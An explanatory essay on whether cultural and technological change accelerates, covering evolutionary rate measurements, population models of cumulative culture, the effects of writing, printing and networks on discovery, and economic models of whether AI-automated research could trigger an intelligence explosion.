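Real traits often reverse the direction of their evolution. After a drought on one of the Galápagos Islands in 1977, the beaks of medium ground finches became about 4% deeper within a generation, because only birds with strong beaks could crack the large seeds that remained. Some years later, heavy rains made small seeds plentiful, and selection favoured smaller beaks. Each change was fast, but a palaeontologist who found the bones a million years from now would see little or no net change.

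In Perreault's data, the measured rate of change over an interval ten times longer is about 4 times lower for artefacts and about 6 times lower for animals. It would be 3.2 times lower for a trait that changes purely at random and 10 times lower for one stuck within fixed limits. Artefacts therefore behave more like the random trait and animals more like the limited one, which helps explain why culture's lead grows with time. A bird's beak must keep working with the rest of the bird, whereas a house can become several times longer if people find a use for the space.

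Measurement error also makes change look faster over short intervals. In *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates over short time scales* (2024), Brian O'Meara and Jeremy Beaulieu argue that errors whose size doesn't depend on the interval account for this pattern in a wide range of biological data. Suppose an archaeologist's estimate of average arrowhead size is 1% too high. This error by itself looks like a change of about 1,000 darwins over ten years, but only about one darwin over 10,000 years. O'Meara and Beaulieu also shuffled the amounts of change in real data among the intervals, and the result looked practically the same.

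If they are right, we can learn little about either culture or genes from very short intervals. Error might even be why Perreault's lines meet at about a month, when there has been hardly any real change to measure.

Comparing rates measured over different lengths of time can make a modest difference between cultural and biological change look enormous. By Perreault's fitted lines, an artefact measured over ten years typically changes about 20,000 times as fast as an animal measured over a million years. If both are measured over ten years, the artefact changes only 2.3 times as fast.

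Hall mixes intervals in this way when he judges genes over geological ages and the internet over a few decades. He counts significant changes rather than millimetres, so we can't use Perreault's figures to correct his. But the choice of interval can still affect his comparison. A biologist who watched finches for ten years would not conclude that evolution takes millions of years, and a historian looking back on the internet a million years later might see a single event.

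The trap also affects comparisons within culture. In Perreault's data, artefacts ten times as old changed about 1.8 times more slowly, which looks like acceleration. But archaeologists date older finds less precisely and compare layers that are further apart, so they measure older changes over longer intervals. If those intervals grew by a factor of only 2.6 with each tenfold increase in age, that alone would produce the whole trend. Perreault thinks this effect could explain much of the apparent acceleration in the archaeological record.

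Comparing two species over the same period avoids the problem. Within the last 100,000 years or so, humans have spread from Africa into deserts, rainforests and the Arctic with only small changes to their bodies. Chimpanzees have had just as long and are still confined to Africa. This is probably better evidence of how fast culture changes than any measurement of arrowheads, because people used culture to solve problems that would otherwise have required new anatomy.

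### Whether the gains are kept

Culture can change quickly without adding to the growth of knowledge if each generation forgets what the last one learned. Culture is cumulative when people build on inherited techniques until the result exceeds what one person could invent. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (2025) notes that many animals have traditions, but a tradition is cumulative only if later learners improve on what earlier ones devised. Psychologists call this a ratchet effect, after the toothed wheel that turns in only one direction.

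*Game-Changing Innovations* (2016) describes an archaeological record in which long periods of little change alternate with bursts of invention, and some populations have lost much of their accumulated culture.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich offered an explanation for such losses in 2004. In his model, everyone in a population of N people tries to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse than their model, but a few do better through luck or a useful mistake, and the next generation copies the best of them. The average skill changes in each generation by

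−α + β·(0.577 + ln N)

α is how far a typical copy falls short, which is larger for difficult skills, and β measures how much the copies vary. A larger population is more likely to include someone who surpasses the person they copy. Skill improves only if the population size, N, is above e^(α/β − 0.577), and otherwise it declines. If α is 7 times β, the population needs about 600 people to keep the skill, and for a harder skill, with α at 9 times β, it needs about 4,500.

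Henrich applied this to Tasmania, one of the isolated regions that Kremer compared, where about 4,000 people lived when Europeans arrived. Under the model, Tasmanians would have kept the easier skill and gradually lost the harder one. Their toolkit was one of the simplest known to anthropologists. Excavations turned up fish bones and bone tools in the older layers. Both had disappeared by about 3,500 years ago, although the sea was still full of fish. Henrich also counted barbed spears, nets and fitted winter clothing among the losses.

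Several archaeologists dispute this account. Dwight Read replied in 2006 that hunter-gatherers' tools depend on the risks they face in getting food, and that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for their way of life. The Tasmanians may have given up fish because seals and shellfish provided more food for less work. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that the evidence does not support a general link between population and complex technology. People might have used bone tools to sew warm clothes during the Ice Age and stopped when the climate became milder. Nets and barbed spears would leave few traces even if the early Tasmanians had them, so it is hard to show that later Tasmanians lost them.

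Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. In a 2010 study of ten Pacific island societies, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found that larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones. Studies of hunter-gatherers have often found no such relation. In a 2013 experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues, volunteers in groups of two to sixteen learned to make a simple arrowhead and a complicated fishing net on a computer. Larger groups were better at preserving the net's design. The experiment supports Henrich's mechanism, but it can't show that the mechanism operated in Tasmania, a single case with several plausible causes.

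Bentley and O’Brien (2012) suggest in *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information* that the pace of cultural change may usually depend on population, because more people can find and preserve more solutions. Kremer made a similar point, but population has a much weaker effect in Henrich's formula, which uses its logarithm. In Kremer's model, technology improves a thousand times as fast with a thousand times as many people. In Henrich's, with α seven times β, skill improves less than five times as fast when the population grows from 4,000 to 4 million. If Henrich's formula is right, population growth can prevent a collapse without producing much acceleration.

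Even a large population that forgets nothing could run out of time to invent. Alex Mesoudi showed this in a 2011 model in which people must learn what earlier generations knew before they can add to it. In a simplified version, each generation has 40 years to learn and invent, and each year spent inventing produces knowledge that takes the next generation a tenth of a year to learn. The first generation has nothing to learn and adds knowledge that takes four years to learn. The second spends four years learning it, has 36 left and adds another 3.6 years of learning. After seven generations the whole stock takes 21 years to learn, and after twenty it takes 35. The total approaches 40 years but never reaches it, because each generation has less time left to invent.

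This is the burden of knowledge in science, extended to culture in general. It limits the stock of knowledge even though there are unlimited things to discover. If people could learn everything in half the time, the stock could grow twice as large. Faster copying between people helps only if it also shortens each person's learning time.

### Fast change and slow learning

Perreault's rates ignore direction. If a people's arrowheads halve in length over a thousand years, the rate is 693 darwins, the same as if they had doubled. A society losing its skills could therefore have the same rate of change as one inventing new ones.

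Much cultural change has little to do with knowledge. The bore of English clay pipes narrowed so regularly in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries that archaeologists use it to date sites, but the rate of narrowing doesn't measure how fast smokers were learning. People can also preserve accumulated knowledge while the things they make barely change. Perreault mentions that Japanese smiths made swords in essentially the same way for nearly 700 years, though each generation had to master a very difficult craft.

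Some authors use "fast cultural evolution" in another sense. In *Schrödinger's What is Life?*, the term refers to how quickly things spread. Farming took thousands of years to spread, while a new gadget takes months. Things can spread quickly without much learning, as rumours do.

Lambert's results are therefore compatible with rapid growth of knowledge. A car from 2010 may be about the same length as one from 1960 but use less fuel and protect its passengers better. Medical articles may return to the same topics because doctors keep finding better treatments for the same diseases. A test of the argument from channels would have to measure how well things work, or how much people must know to make them.

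Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault attempted the second kind of measurement in 2024. They counted the steps needed to make stone tools from the last 3.3 million years and compared them with what apes and inexperienced human toolmakers can manage without a long tradition to draw on. Stone tools did not clearly exceed that level until about 600,000 years ago. Some knowledge may have accumulated earlier in skills that left no trace, such as finding food, but the tools from the first 2.7 million years provide no clear evidence of it. For more than a million of those years, toolmakers kept making the same basic kind of hand axe.

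If stone tools are a fair guide, culture added little for four-fifths of its history to what a single toolmaker could work out. Henrich's and Mesoudi's models suggest that better memories, more reliable copying or larger groups could each have changed that.

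## Whether writing and networks sped up discovery

If poor memory and unreliable copying had been holding culture back, writing, print and computer networks should each have sped up discovery. The argument from channels assumes that they did, but its evidence often doesn't distinguish between how fast people send information, how fast they store it and how fast they discover something new.

The history of genetics shows that the speed at which findings travel may have little effect on how quickly they are made or noticed. Gregor Mendel began crossing peas in 1856 and spent eight years working out the basic rules of heredity. A local journal printed his paper in 1866, and copies went to more than a hundred libraries and societies, but hardly anyone took notice until 1900, 44 years after he began. The post accounted for only a few weeks of that time.

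The title of *The Rapid Evolution of Knowledge* conflates how fast ideas spread with how fast people come up with them. The paper's figures for the spread of ideas don't include the time it takes to come up with one.

### How much faster sending became

In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen estimated that a courier who took a month to deliver a letter of 10,000 bytes sent 0.03 bits a second. A telegraph operator sent about 3 bits a second, the first computer links of the 1960s carried 300, and fibre-optic cables now carry billions. Transmission speed has therefore increased about 100 billion times in 200 years, which Heylighen cites as a sign that innovation is growing faster than exponentially.

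The courier's rate depends on what he carries. With a hundred paperbacks in his saddlebags, he would send about 77 bits a second, about 25 times the telegraph's rate. The telegraph's advantage was that a short message arrived within minutes instead of a month. Couriers can still be faster than networks for large amounts of data. For the first image of a black hole, astronomers flew their disks to a central site because sending the data over a network would have taken too long.

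Suppose two scientific collaborators need two years of work and one exchange of letters, with each letter taking a month to arrive. Instant messaging would cut the project from 26 months to 24, making it about 8% faster. Increasing the connection's capacity a billionfold would save no more time unless the collaborators were short of data.

No measure of discovery has grown nearly as much as the speed of sending information, which rose 100 billion-fold. The number of scientific papers is a generous measure, since many papers contain little that is new. If it had grown at the modern rate of 4% a year for all 200 years, it would have risen about 2,500-fold, or roughly one doubling for each tenfold increase in sending speed. Much of the growth in papers also came from an increase in the number of scientists, whose individual research productivity appears to have fallen.

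Heylighen admits that the internet does not yet work as his argument requires. A discovery posted online could improve lives everywhere within days, but he thinks it is more likely to get buried under less relevant material. Bentley and O'Brien similarly suggest that the internet may be overwhelming people's ability to find what matters.

### A bit a year against a hundred billion

The physicist Stephen Hawking (1996), in *Life in the Universe*, compared genes and books by the amount of information involved. He estimated that the useful information in human DNA has changed by a few million bits in the several million years since our ancestors were apes, or about one bit a year. Publishers bring out about 50,000 new books in English each year, which comes to 100 billion bits at two million bits a book.

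Hawking called most of this text "garbage", but he thought that useful information still builds up millions, if not billions, of times faster in books than in DNA. The figure depends on what share of the text is useful, which Hawking did not estimate. It would be a billion if one bit in 100 were useful, and a million if one in 100,000 were.

He also measured the two channels at different stages. His figure for DNA counts only changes that lasted, while his figure for books counts everything publishers printed. It would be fairer to compare new text with new mutations. Each baby has about 65 of them, so about 130 million births a year produce over eight billion mutations. At two bits each, that is about 17 billion bits a year, roughly a sixth of the figure for books. Nearly all of these mutations are useless or harmful, so their total is a poor measure of what the species has learned, just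 as the number of printed pages is a poor measure of what its scientists have learned.

The amount of text is a poor measure of the knowledge it contains, even within books. James Watson and Francis Crick announced the structure of DNA in 1953 in about 900 words, roughly 2% of the length of one of Hawking's paperbacks.

Hawking concluded that knowledge could not keep growing exponentially for long while human brains stayed as they were. Someone who read a book a day would need about 15,000 years to get through a national library, so people have to specialise ever more narrowly. He expected people to escape this limit by redesigning their own DNA or by building machines that could redesign themselves.

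### What writing made possible

Writing allows discoveries that no one could make in a lifetime. Around 130 BC, the Greek astronomer Hipparchus compared the position of the star Spica with a measurement that Timocharis had made about 150 years earlier. The star had shifted by about two degrees relative to the equinox. At one degree every 72 years, an astronomer who watched for 40 years would have seen a shift of about half a degree and could easily have mistaken it for measurement error. The old record made the discovery possible, and it would have done so however slowly it reached Hipparchus.

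Writing also changes how people arrange what they know. Many of the earliest clay tablets are accounts, and others are lists of words. The anthropologist Jack Goody argued in *The Domestication of the Savage Mind* (1977) that lists and tables make people sort things in ways that conversation rarely requires. An empty cell in a table shows that something is missing. It is also easier to notice a contradiction between two written statements side by side than between two remarks made a month apart.

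The third benefit is the criticism that Popper and Hall valued, but writing a claim down doesn't ensure that anyone will look for its faults. In the second century, the physician Galen described a net of blood vessels at the base of the human brain. He had seen it in animals such as oxen, but people don't have one. Physicians copied and taught the mistake for more than a thousand years before sixteenth-century anatomists, including Andreas Vesalius, rejected it.

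The larger difficulty for the argument is that writing began around 3000 BC, but modern science took shape some 4,500 years later. Those years produced Greek geometry, Babylonian astronomy and Indian numerals, but if writing by itself made discovery much faster, it is hard to explain why modern science took so long.

Defenders of the accelerating-change argument can reply that few people could read, libraries burned and books were scarce. *The impact of the printing press in Europe* (2024), a set of Boston University lecture slides, puts the time needed to copy one Bible by hand at a year. These are good explanations, but each implies that the later speed-up was partly due to something other than writing, such as schools, cheap paper or the habit of testing claims by experiment.

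### Large states first, then better records

*Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (Shin, Price and colleagues, 2020) used Seshat, a database that describes past societies century by century, to look for the effects of writing. It drew on 414 records of 285 polities, a term that covers everything from independent villages to empires.

Earlier researchers had reduced the records to nine characteristics, including population, territory, writing and money, and had combined these into overall scores. One score measures general development and captures 77% of the variation. Another captures only 6%, but it is higher the more developed a polity's writing, texts and money are for its size. Shin and colleagues plotted the second score against the first and found a zigzag. Small polities mainly grew in size until they reached what Shin and colleagues call the scale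 threshold. Record-keeping and money then developed faster than size until the information threshold, after which polities again mainly grew in size. Upper Egypt was near the scale threshold around 3600 BC and near the information threshold around 2100 BC.

Shin and colleagues suggest that a state can outgrow its records and must improve them before it can expand much further. This order fits poorly with the argument from channels, because writing appears as a response to earlier growth. Of the American regions they studied, only Cuzco under the Inca passed both thresholds, and it kept records on knotted cords. They conclude that explaining why North American societies had no writing starts with explaining why those societies stayed small. However, their sample leaves out the Maya, who did write, and the Aztecs.

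The study does not isolate cause, because it relies on the order of events and the shape of the graphs. The researchers also warn that the final stretch of the graphs may partly reflect a limit on what the database records. In addition, the study measures the size of states rather than discovery, and an empire can use writing to collect taxes for centuries without learning anything new about nature.

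Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021), in *Rise of the war machines*, came closer to measuring technology. They recorded which of 46 military technologies each of 373 polities used, and tried to predict each region's level of military technology from conditions a century earlier. The technology already in use, world population, closeness to the Silk Routes across Asia, and the spread of iron and cavalry all helped predict it. Neither a polity's size nor a combined score for its government, infrastructure, money and information systems made a detectable difference.

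The time lag makes reverse causation less likely, although some hidden factor could still drive both. The Silk Route result may show only that weapons spread faster along trade routes, not that connection sped up discovery, because Turchin and colleagues counted a technology whether a society invented it or borrowed it.

Other studies provide less independent support than one would expect from their number. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* reviews mathematical and statistical work on history. Six of the eight quantitative studies of social complexity it lists use the Seshat database, so a mistake in the database could affect all six.

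### Printing and the distance from Mainz

Printing has better causal evidence. The economist Jeremiah Dittmar, in *Information technology and economic change* (2011), reports that printers had set up presses in about 200 of more than 1,000 historic European cities by 1500. He found that the cities with presses grew 60% faster between 1500 and 1600 than otherwise similar cities.

Dittmar tested whether printers had simply chosen cities that were about to boom. He found that the cities with presses had shown no advantage before printing arrived. He also used distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg worked, to predict which cities would have a press. Printing spread outwards from Mainz, so nearby cities tended to get presses early, whatever their prospects. The cities predicted to have presses also grew faster.

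The method assumes that distance from Mainz affected sixteenth-century growth only through printing. The Reformation complicates this assumption because it also spread across Europe from Germany, with much help from printers. Dittmar and Seabold later examined what the presses produced and found that books on business skills were associated with city growth, and Protestant works with changes in city institutions. To help separate causation from correlation, they used the deaths of printers, which altered local competition for reasons unrelated to the city's economy.

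Neither study measures discovery. A merchant who learns bookkeeping from a manual may help his city grow without discovering anything new. The case that print sped up science comes mostly from historians. Elizabeth Eisenstein cites Tycho Brahe, who as a teenager could buy printed tables based on both Ptolemy and Copernicus. In 1563 he checked them against a conjunction of Jupiter and Saturn and found that both gave the wrong date for it. The errors helped persuade him to spend his life making better measurements.

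The history of printing in China is evidence that the press alone did not cause Europe's burst of science. Chinese printers had movable type several centuries before Gutenberg, and no comparable burst followed. Movable type was less useful for Chinese, which has thousands of characters, than for an alphabet, but printers there still produced large numbers of books from carved wooden blocks.

### Networks, collaboration and citation

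BITNET, an early computer network, linked American universities from 1981 and gave researchers email years before the web. Universities joined at different times, so Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb (2008), in *Restructuring Research*, could compare how often pairs of universities published together in seven leading engineering journals before and after both had connected. Collaboration rose by about 40% on average. Middle-ranked universities gained most, largely by working more with top-ranked ones, and the effect was strongest for pairs located in the same area.

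Universities might have joined when their engineers were becoming more active, which would exaggerate the effect. Comparing many pairs over time reduces this problem. A larger limitation is that the study measured joint papers, which can increase while the total number of papers falls, as when two engineers write one paper together instead of one each.

A randomised experiment on Wikipedia gives stronger evidence of cause. Neil Thompson and Douglas Hanley (2017) commissioned new chemistry articles, published a random half of them on the site and held back the rest. Later journal papers drew more of their wording from the published articles than from those held back. Wikipedia therefore changes what scientists write, but this is still the spread of existing knowledge. Kevin Kelly makes a similar point in The Technium's *Technology, or the Evolution of Evolution*, observing that the encyclopedia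 spreads what society knows and by design does not seem to produce anything new.

Easier access may even narrow what scientists read. The sociologist James Evans (2008) examined 34 million articles and found that as more of a journal's issues came online, citations shifted to newer articles and concentrated on fewer of them. Scientists who search online can go straight to the papers that everybody else cites and miss the ones they would have come across while leafing through a bound volume.

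Others found the opposite trend in science as a whole. Vincent Larivière and colleagues (2009) reported that citations had become less concentrated over the twentieth century and that a smaller share of papers went uncited. Researchers at Google Scholar found that 36% of citations in 2013 were to articles at least ten years old, up from about 28% in 1990. These findings make it hard to argue that the internet has left scientists reading less widely. They don't directly refute Evans, though, because online access could narrow citation while something else broadens it more.

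The growth of science may be a bigger problem for discovery than the internet. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) studied 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field produced about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it produced 100,000. The most-cited papers also stayed at the top longer in large fields. Chu and Evans argue that readers who face too many new papers fall back on the ones they already know, so it is harder for new ideas to become known.

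A stable set of leading papers could also mean that a field has found something true. Large fields tend to be older, and older fields may have fewer basic questions left. Still, if crowding explains even part of the pattern, cheaper publishing could slow the uptake of new ideas while it speeds up the rest of research.

### When less connection works better

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) tested the effect of connection directly. Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?* reports that 144 students took part in groups of six. Each student had 72 attempts to make a remedy for an imaginary virus by mixing three ingredients. Some mixtures unlocked new ingredients along one of two lines of development, A and B. The best remedies required ingredients from far along both lines.

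In half the groups, everyone saw everyone else's remedies after each attempt. In the other half, students worked in pairs, and from the thirty-sixth attempt on, one person occasionally visited another pair.

| | Fully connected (12 groups) | Partly connected (12 groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the third A ingredient | 6 | 11 |
| Reached the third B ingredient | 4 | 8 |
| Reached both | 0 | 7 |

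If the level of connection had made no difference, the chance of all seven successes falling in the partly connected groups would have been about 1 in 440. The fully connected groups did better at first, but their students usually copied a useful new ingredient within two attempts, so the whole group soon settled on one line of development and had nothing to combine it with. On average, these groups produced their best remedy by the thirty-fifth attempt.

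The result depends on the task, which the researchers built so that progress eventually required combining two lines of development. In an earlier experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, better-connected groups did better at searching a map for the most rewarding spot, but there a lucky jump could take anyone to a better place. Derex and Boyd argue that technology is more like the remedy task, in which nobody could reach the later ingredients without the earlier ones.

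The experiments also made copying easy, so small groups ran little risk of losing what they had learned. Outside the laboratory, isolated groups can lose knowledge, as the disputed case of Tasmania may show. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, concluded that an intermediate level of separation between groups is best. Some hunter-gatherer groups may be separated to about that degree. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes the BaYaka of central Africa, who use 32 medicinal plants, although no individual knows all of them.

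The experiment makes it harder to assume that faster channels will keep speeding up discovery. A network that shows every result to everyone at once is close to the fully connected condition, which did well early and then stopped improving. Fields, languages and rival schools protect real science from this by keeping people partly apart, and better networks do not remove all of these divisions.

### AI tools and the range of topics

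Artificial intelligence may push scientists towards the same topics. Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers had relied on AI methods. Scientists who used these methods published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and began leading research projects 1.37 years earlier.

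Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by placing papers in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together. Papers that used AI covered a 4.63% smaller range, and the papers that cited them engaged with one another 22% less. The researchers think AI draws people towards questions that already have plenty of data.

The career figures probably exaggerate the effect of the tools, because ambitious scientists in well-funded laboratories may be more likely to adopt them. The narrowing is also small and might fade as data become available on more subjects. Most of the papers predate chatbots, so the study mainly concerns earlier kinds of machine learning.

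Language models may affect reading differently. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) studied papers posted online before formal publication. Researchers who began using language models then posted 24% to 89% more papers, depending on their field and background, and cited a more varied literature. But polished prose became a less reliable sign of good work. If there are more papers and their quality is harder to judge, the crowding that Chu and Evans describe could get worse.

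### What happens when a channel opens or closes

Natural experiments with older channels of communication come closest to measuring discovery. The First World War cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side, and a boycott of German and Austrian scientists continued afterwards. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger (2018) compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on research from home. After 1914, the first group published fewer papers in top journals, produced less Nobel-nominated work and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

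Britain provided the reverse case in 1840, when a uniform charge of one penny replaced postage that rose with distance. In *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, Walker Hanlon and colleagues (2022) compared pairs of places where the price fell much more with pairs where it fell less, and found that cheaper letters led to more citations between scientists and more patents.

The next table sets out the best causal evidence for each channel.

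| Channel | How researchers isolated cause | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | They could not, and relied on the order of events | Size of states |
| Printing | Distance from Mainz, deaths of printers | Growth of cities, spread of business skills |
| Post and scientific journals | Penny postage, the break in contact after 1914 | Patents, top papers, Nobel-nominated work |
| Computer networks | Dates of joining BITNET, a randomised trial on Wikipedia | Joint papers, wording of papers |

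There is causal evidence that letters and journals, which belong to the age of print, sped up discovery. For computer networks, the comparable evidence concerns transmission and collaboration. Networks may well have sped up discovery too, since they do the work of letters and journals faster, but that improvement could matter much less than the introduction of letters and journals did. Jeffrey Furman, Markus Nagler and Martin Watzinger (2021) found that when American cities opened patent libraries, local patenting rose by between 8% and 20%. This effect disappeared once inventors could read patents on the internet. The internet thus replaced the libraries, giving people who lived far from one a real gain, though only of tens of per cent.

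Gains of this kind need not produce lasting acceleration. A better channel, in the simplest case, raises the constant θ in the growth equation with research effort, dK/dt = θ·S^λ·K^φ. If φ is below 1, the long-run growth rate, λn/(1 − φ), does not depend on θ, so growth speeds up for a while and then returns to its old rate. With φ = −2, doubling θ eventually makes the stock of knowledge 26% larger than it would have been.

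A communication channel could change the long-run rate of discovery by raising φ, which requires its benefit to grow as knowledge accumulates. Search engines might do this, because they help more in a library of a million books than on a single shelf. Crowding in large fields has the opposite effect, since each new paper makes the others slightly harder to notice.

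## Whether AI that does research would renew the acceleration

Better channels helped people share and keep what they discovered, but people still had to make the discoveries. AI that does research would add to research effort, S in the growth equation dK/dt = θ·S^λ·K^φ. It could therefore restore the feedback loop that Kremer described, which broke when richer people began to have fewer children. Human researchers need decades to grow up and study, but a company can start another copy of an AI program it already has.

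GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper of 28 September 2026 by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others, uses "intelligence explosion" to mean the compression of years of AI progress into months or less. It puts the number of people researching the most advanced AI in the thousands and argues that full automation could add the equivalent of millions more. Dong Jing's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese news report on the paper, also mentions that a better underlying model can improve every copy at once, whereas each human student has to learn the same material separately.

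### A fifth channel or a new kind of learner

Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, presents AI as a continuation of the acceleration that began with life. Erden thinks reuse has always driven this acceleration. Evolution builds new abilities from existing biological processes, and engineers build new machines from existing ones. An advanced AI could use what it knows to seek new information, then use it to improve its model of the world. It would also keep what it learned, so nobody would have to train each new generation of experts from the beginning. This would ease the burden of knowledge that limits human researchers.

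Erden doesn't think present methods can do this. A neural network that trains only on a new task tends to lose its ability to do old ones. Developers can mix old examples into the new training, but Erden considers this impractical for a machine that meets millions of different situations over its life.

This is a reasonable objection to a single machine that learns continuously. It is weaker against a company that uses one model to help design the next, because each successor can learn everything from scratch and no single model has to keep learning throughout its life. Erden's comparison with evolution also gives no value for λ or φ, so it can't show whether this loop would speed up.

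In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, Levy (2016) challenges the assumption that humans owe their power to individual intelligence. In 1846, sea ice trapped two British ships at King William Island in the Arctic. The crews were experienced and well equipped, but every man died. A little over 50 years later, the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island and survived with the help of the Netsilik Inuit, who had inherited clothes, tools and hunting methods that no one could have invented alone. Levy concludes that machines with great processing power but no such cumulative culture are unlikely to outcompete people intellectually.

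Levy concedes that AI could acquire culture too, partly from digitised books and journals. The part about digitised text has largely come true, because language models now learn from a very large share of what people have written. But for that culture to grow, AIs would also have to make discoveries that later AIs kept and improved, a process Levy calls a cultural ratchet.

Levy also argues that groups think better when their members disagree, because people are better at finding faults in other people's ideas than in their own. A million copies of one model may share the same blind spots. They might all pursue one promising line of research, as the fully connected groups did in Derex and Boyd's experiment. This is a reason to expect a low λ for copies, meaning that twice as many copies would make far less than twice as much progress.

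### When the loop accelerates

As in Kremer's loop, the percentage growth rate can rise even when φ is low, provided that better knowledge brings in enough extra research. If research effort grows in proportion to knowledge, the condition is

λ > 1 − φ

The left side measures how much extra research helps. The right side measures how quickly further progress gets harder.

In the next table φ is 0.5, so λ has to exceed 0.5 for growth to accelerate. Knowledge starts at 1 and grows by 10% in the first year or so. The second column shows the results for a constant number of researchers.

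| Year | Fixed effort | Effort grows with knowledge, λ = 0.4 | Effort grows with knowledge, λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 4 | 6.2 | 9.3 |
| 50 | 12 | 58 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 36 | 1,024 | infinite |

The first three doublings take 6.7, 6.2 and 5.8 years with λ at 0.6, and 7.2, 7.7 and 8.2 years with λ at 0.4. The loop is useful even in the second case, where knowledge after 50 years is nearly five times what a fixed number of researchers would have produced. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly finds that progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and that a system can begin to amplify itself before anyone sees an acceleration. The last two columns of the table differ by only about 11% after ten years.

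Dividing λ by 1 − φ gives the return to research, which has to be above 1. The estimates by Bloom and colleagues imply about 0.3 for the American economy and 5 for computer chips. For AI, Dong reports that the paper by Hinton, Bengio and others cites central estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9, based on the history of three areas of AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a value of 1, exactly the threshold. A fairly small error could therefore reverse the conclusion.

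In their paper, Hinton, Bengio and others calculate that AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so that a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The calculation assumes that AI takes over all of AI research and that the returns to that research stay about as high as they have been.

### Computing power, experiments and human tasks

AIs that do research need computers to run on and more for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models. Most of the rest went on experiments. If a new idea is worth little until someone tests it, a million extra researchers sharing the same machines will spend most of their time waiting to use them. Research effort would then grow only as fast as the supply of chips, which has recently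 risen about 3.3-fold a year. Economists have tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing, but the results are inconclusive.

Tasks that only people can do have a similar effect. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives the example of a process in which nine-tenths of the steps can be sped up and the rest cannot. Even if the nine-tenths took no time, the whole process would be only ten times faster.

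The easiest parts of research to automate may also have the least room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues consider a program with two necessary parts that use equal amounts of computing. If AI made one part a thousand times more efficient but couldn't improve the other, the program would still need about half as much computing as before. They expect such uneven progress to produce growth spurts, in which AI research speeds up for a while and then stalls at the part AI can't improve.

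Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves a program to a robot that helps pick apples. Several prominent researchers think such agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit, meaning the easy improvements. If they are right, running more copies of an agent will find the easy improvements sooner but won't find harder ones. Only a better model would find those, and the feedback loop from AI research to better AI depends on whether the improvements found so far help people build one.

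Some limits can loosen as better AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data. Growth in computing can then become part of the loop. Cunningham and colleagues expect this economic loop to be slower than the software loop, since companies first have to sell the product and build the data centres. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek report on the Hinton paper, notes that the paper accepts that limited hardware, tasks that are hard to automate and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion.

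### Thorstad and Felten on diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad criticizes the claim that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond the human level. He thinks such a strong claim needs unusually strong evidence. Besides bottlenecks, he points to physical limits, the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, and the weak link between computing power and intelligence.

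Thorstad's examples of falling returns include drug development. After adjusting for inflation, American regulators approved more than 40 drugs for each billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. He argues that replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't solve this problem, because the easy discoveries would still be gone. He accepts that machines would cope better with the burden of knowledge.

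He is right about the easy discoveries, but falling returns don't rule out acceleration if the number of researchers can grow fast enough. His other main example is computer chips, but between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip rose far more than research productivity fell. If the number of chip researchers had grown in proportion to transistor counts, progress would have accelerated enormously. Chips are therefore one of the best examples of a field that could have met the condition.

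Thorstad's better point is that past returns may not last. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that a more intelligent designer will always produce proportionately more intelligent machines. He supported this by comparing the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person, since a modest difference in ability seemed to separate someone who could design a computer from someone who could not. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of a field, when discoveries were easiest, and that many people may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

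The same doubt applies to a return of 1.2 to 1.9 measured from past AI research. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, so shrinking them further is much harder than it was in 1971. These limits affect software less directly. Cunningham and colleagues report that better methods cut the computing needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. But nobody knows how much further the computing needed can fall.

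Diminishing returns can also appear between a machine's power and what it achieves. In a 2018 post on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, the computer scientist Edward Felten observed that chess programs had improved in nearly a straight line for over 30 years, even though computer speed and program efficiency had both grown exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, he argued, there will be no intelligence explosion. If a machine's ability to improve its successor grows with the logarithm of its intelligence, a machine a million times as intelligent as the first has only twice the design ability of one a thousand times as intelligent. Intelligence then grows only slightly faster than in a straight line.

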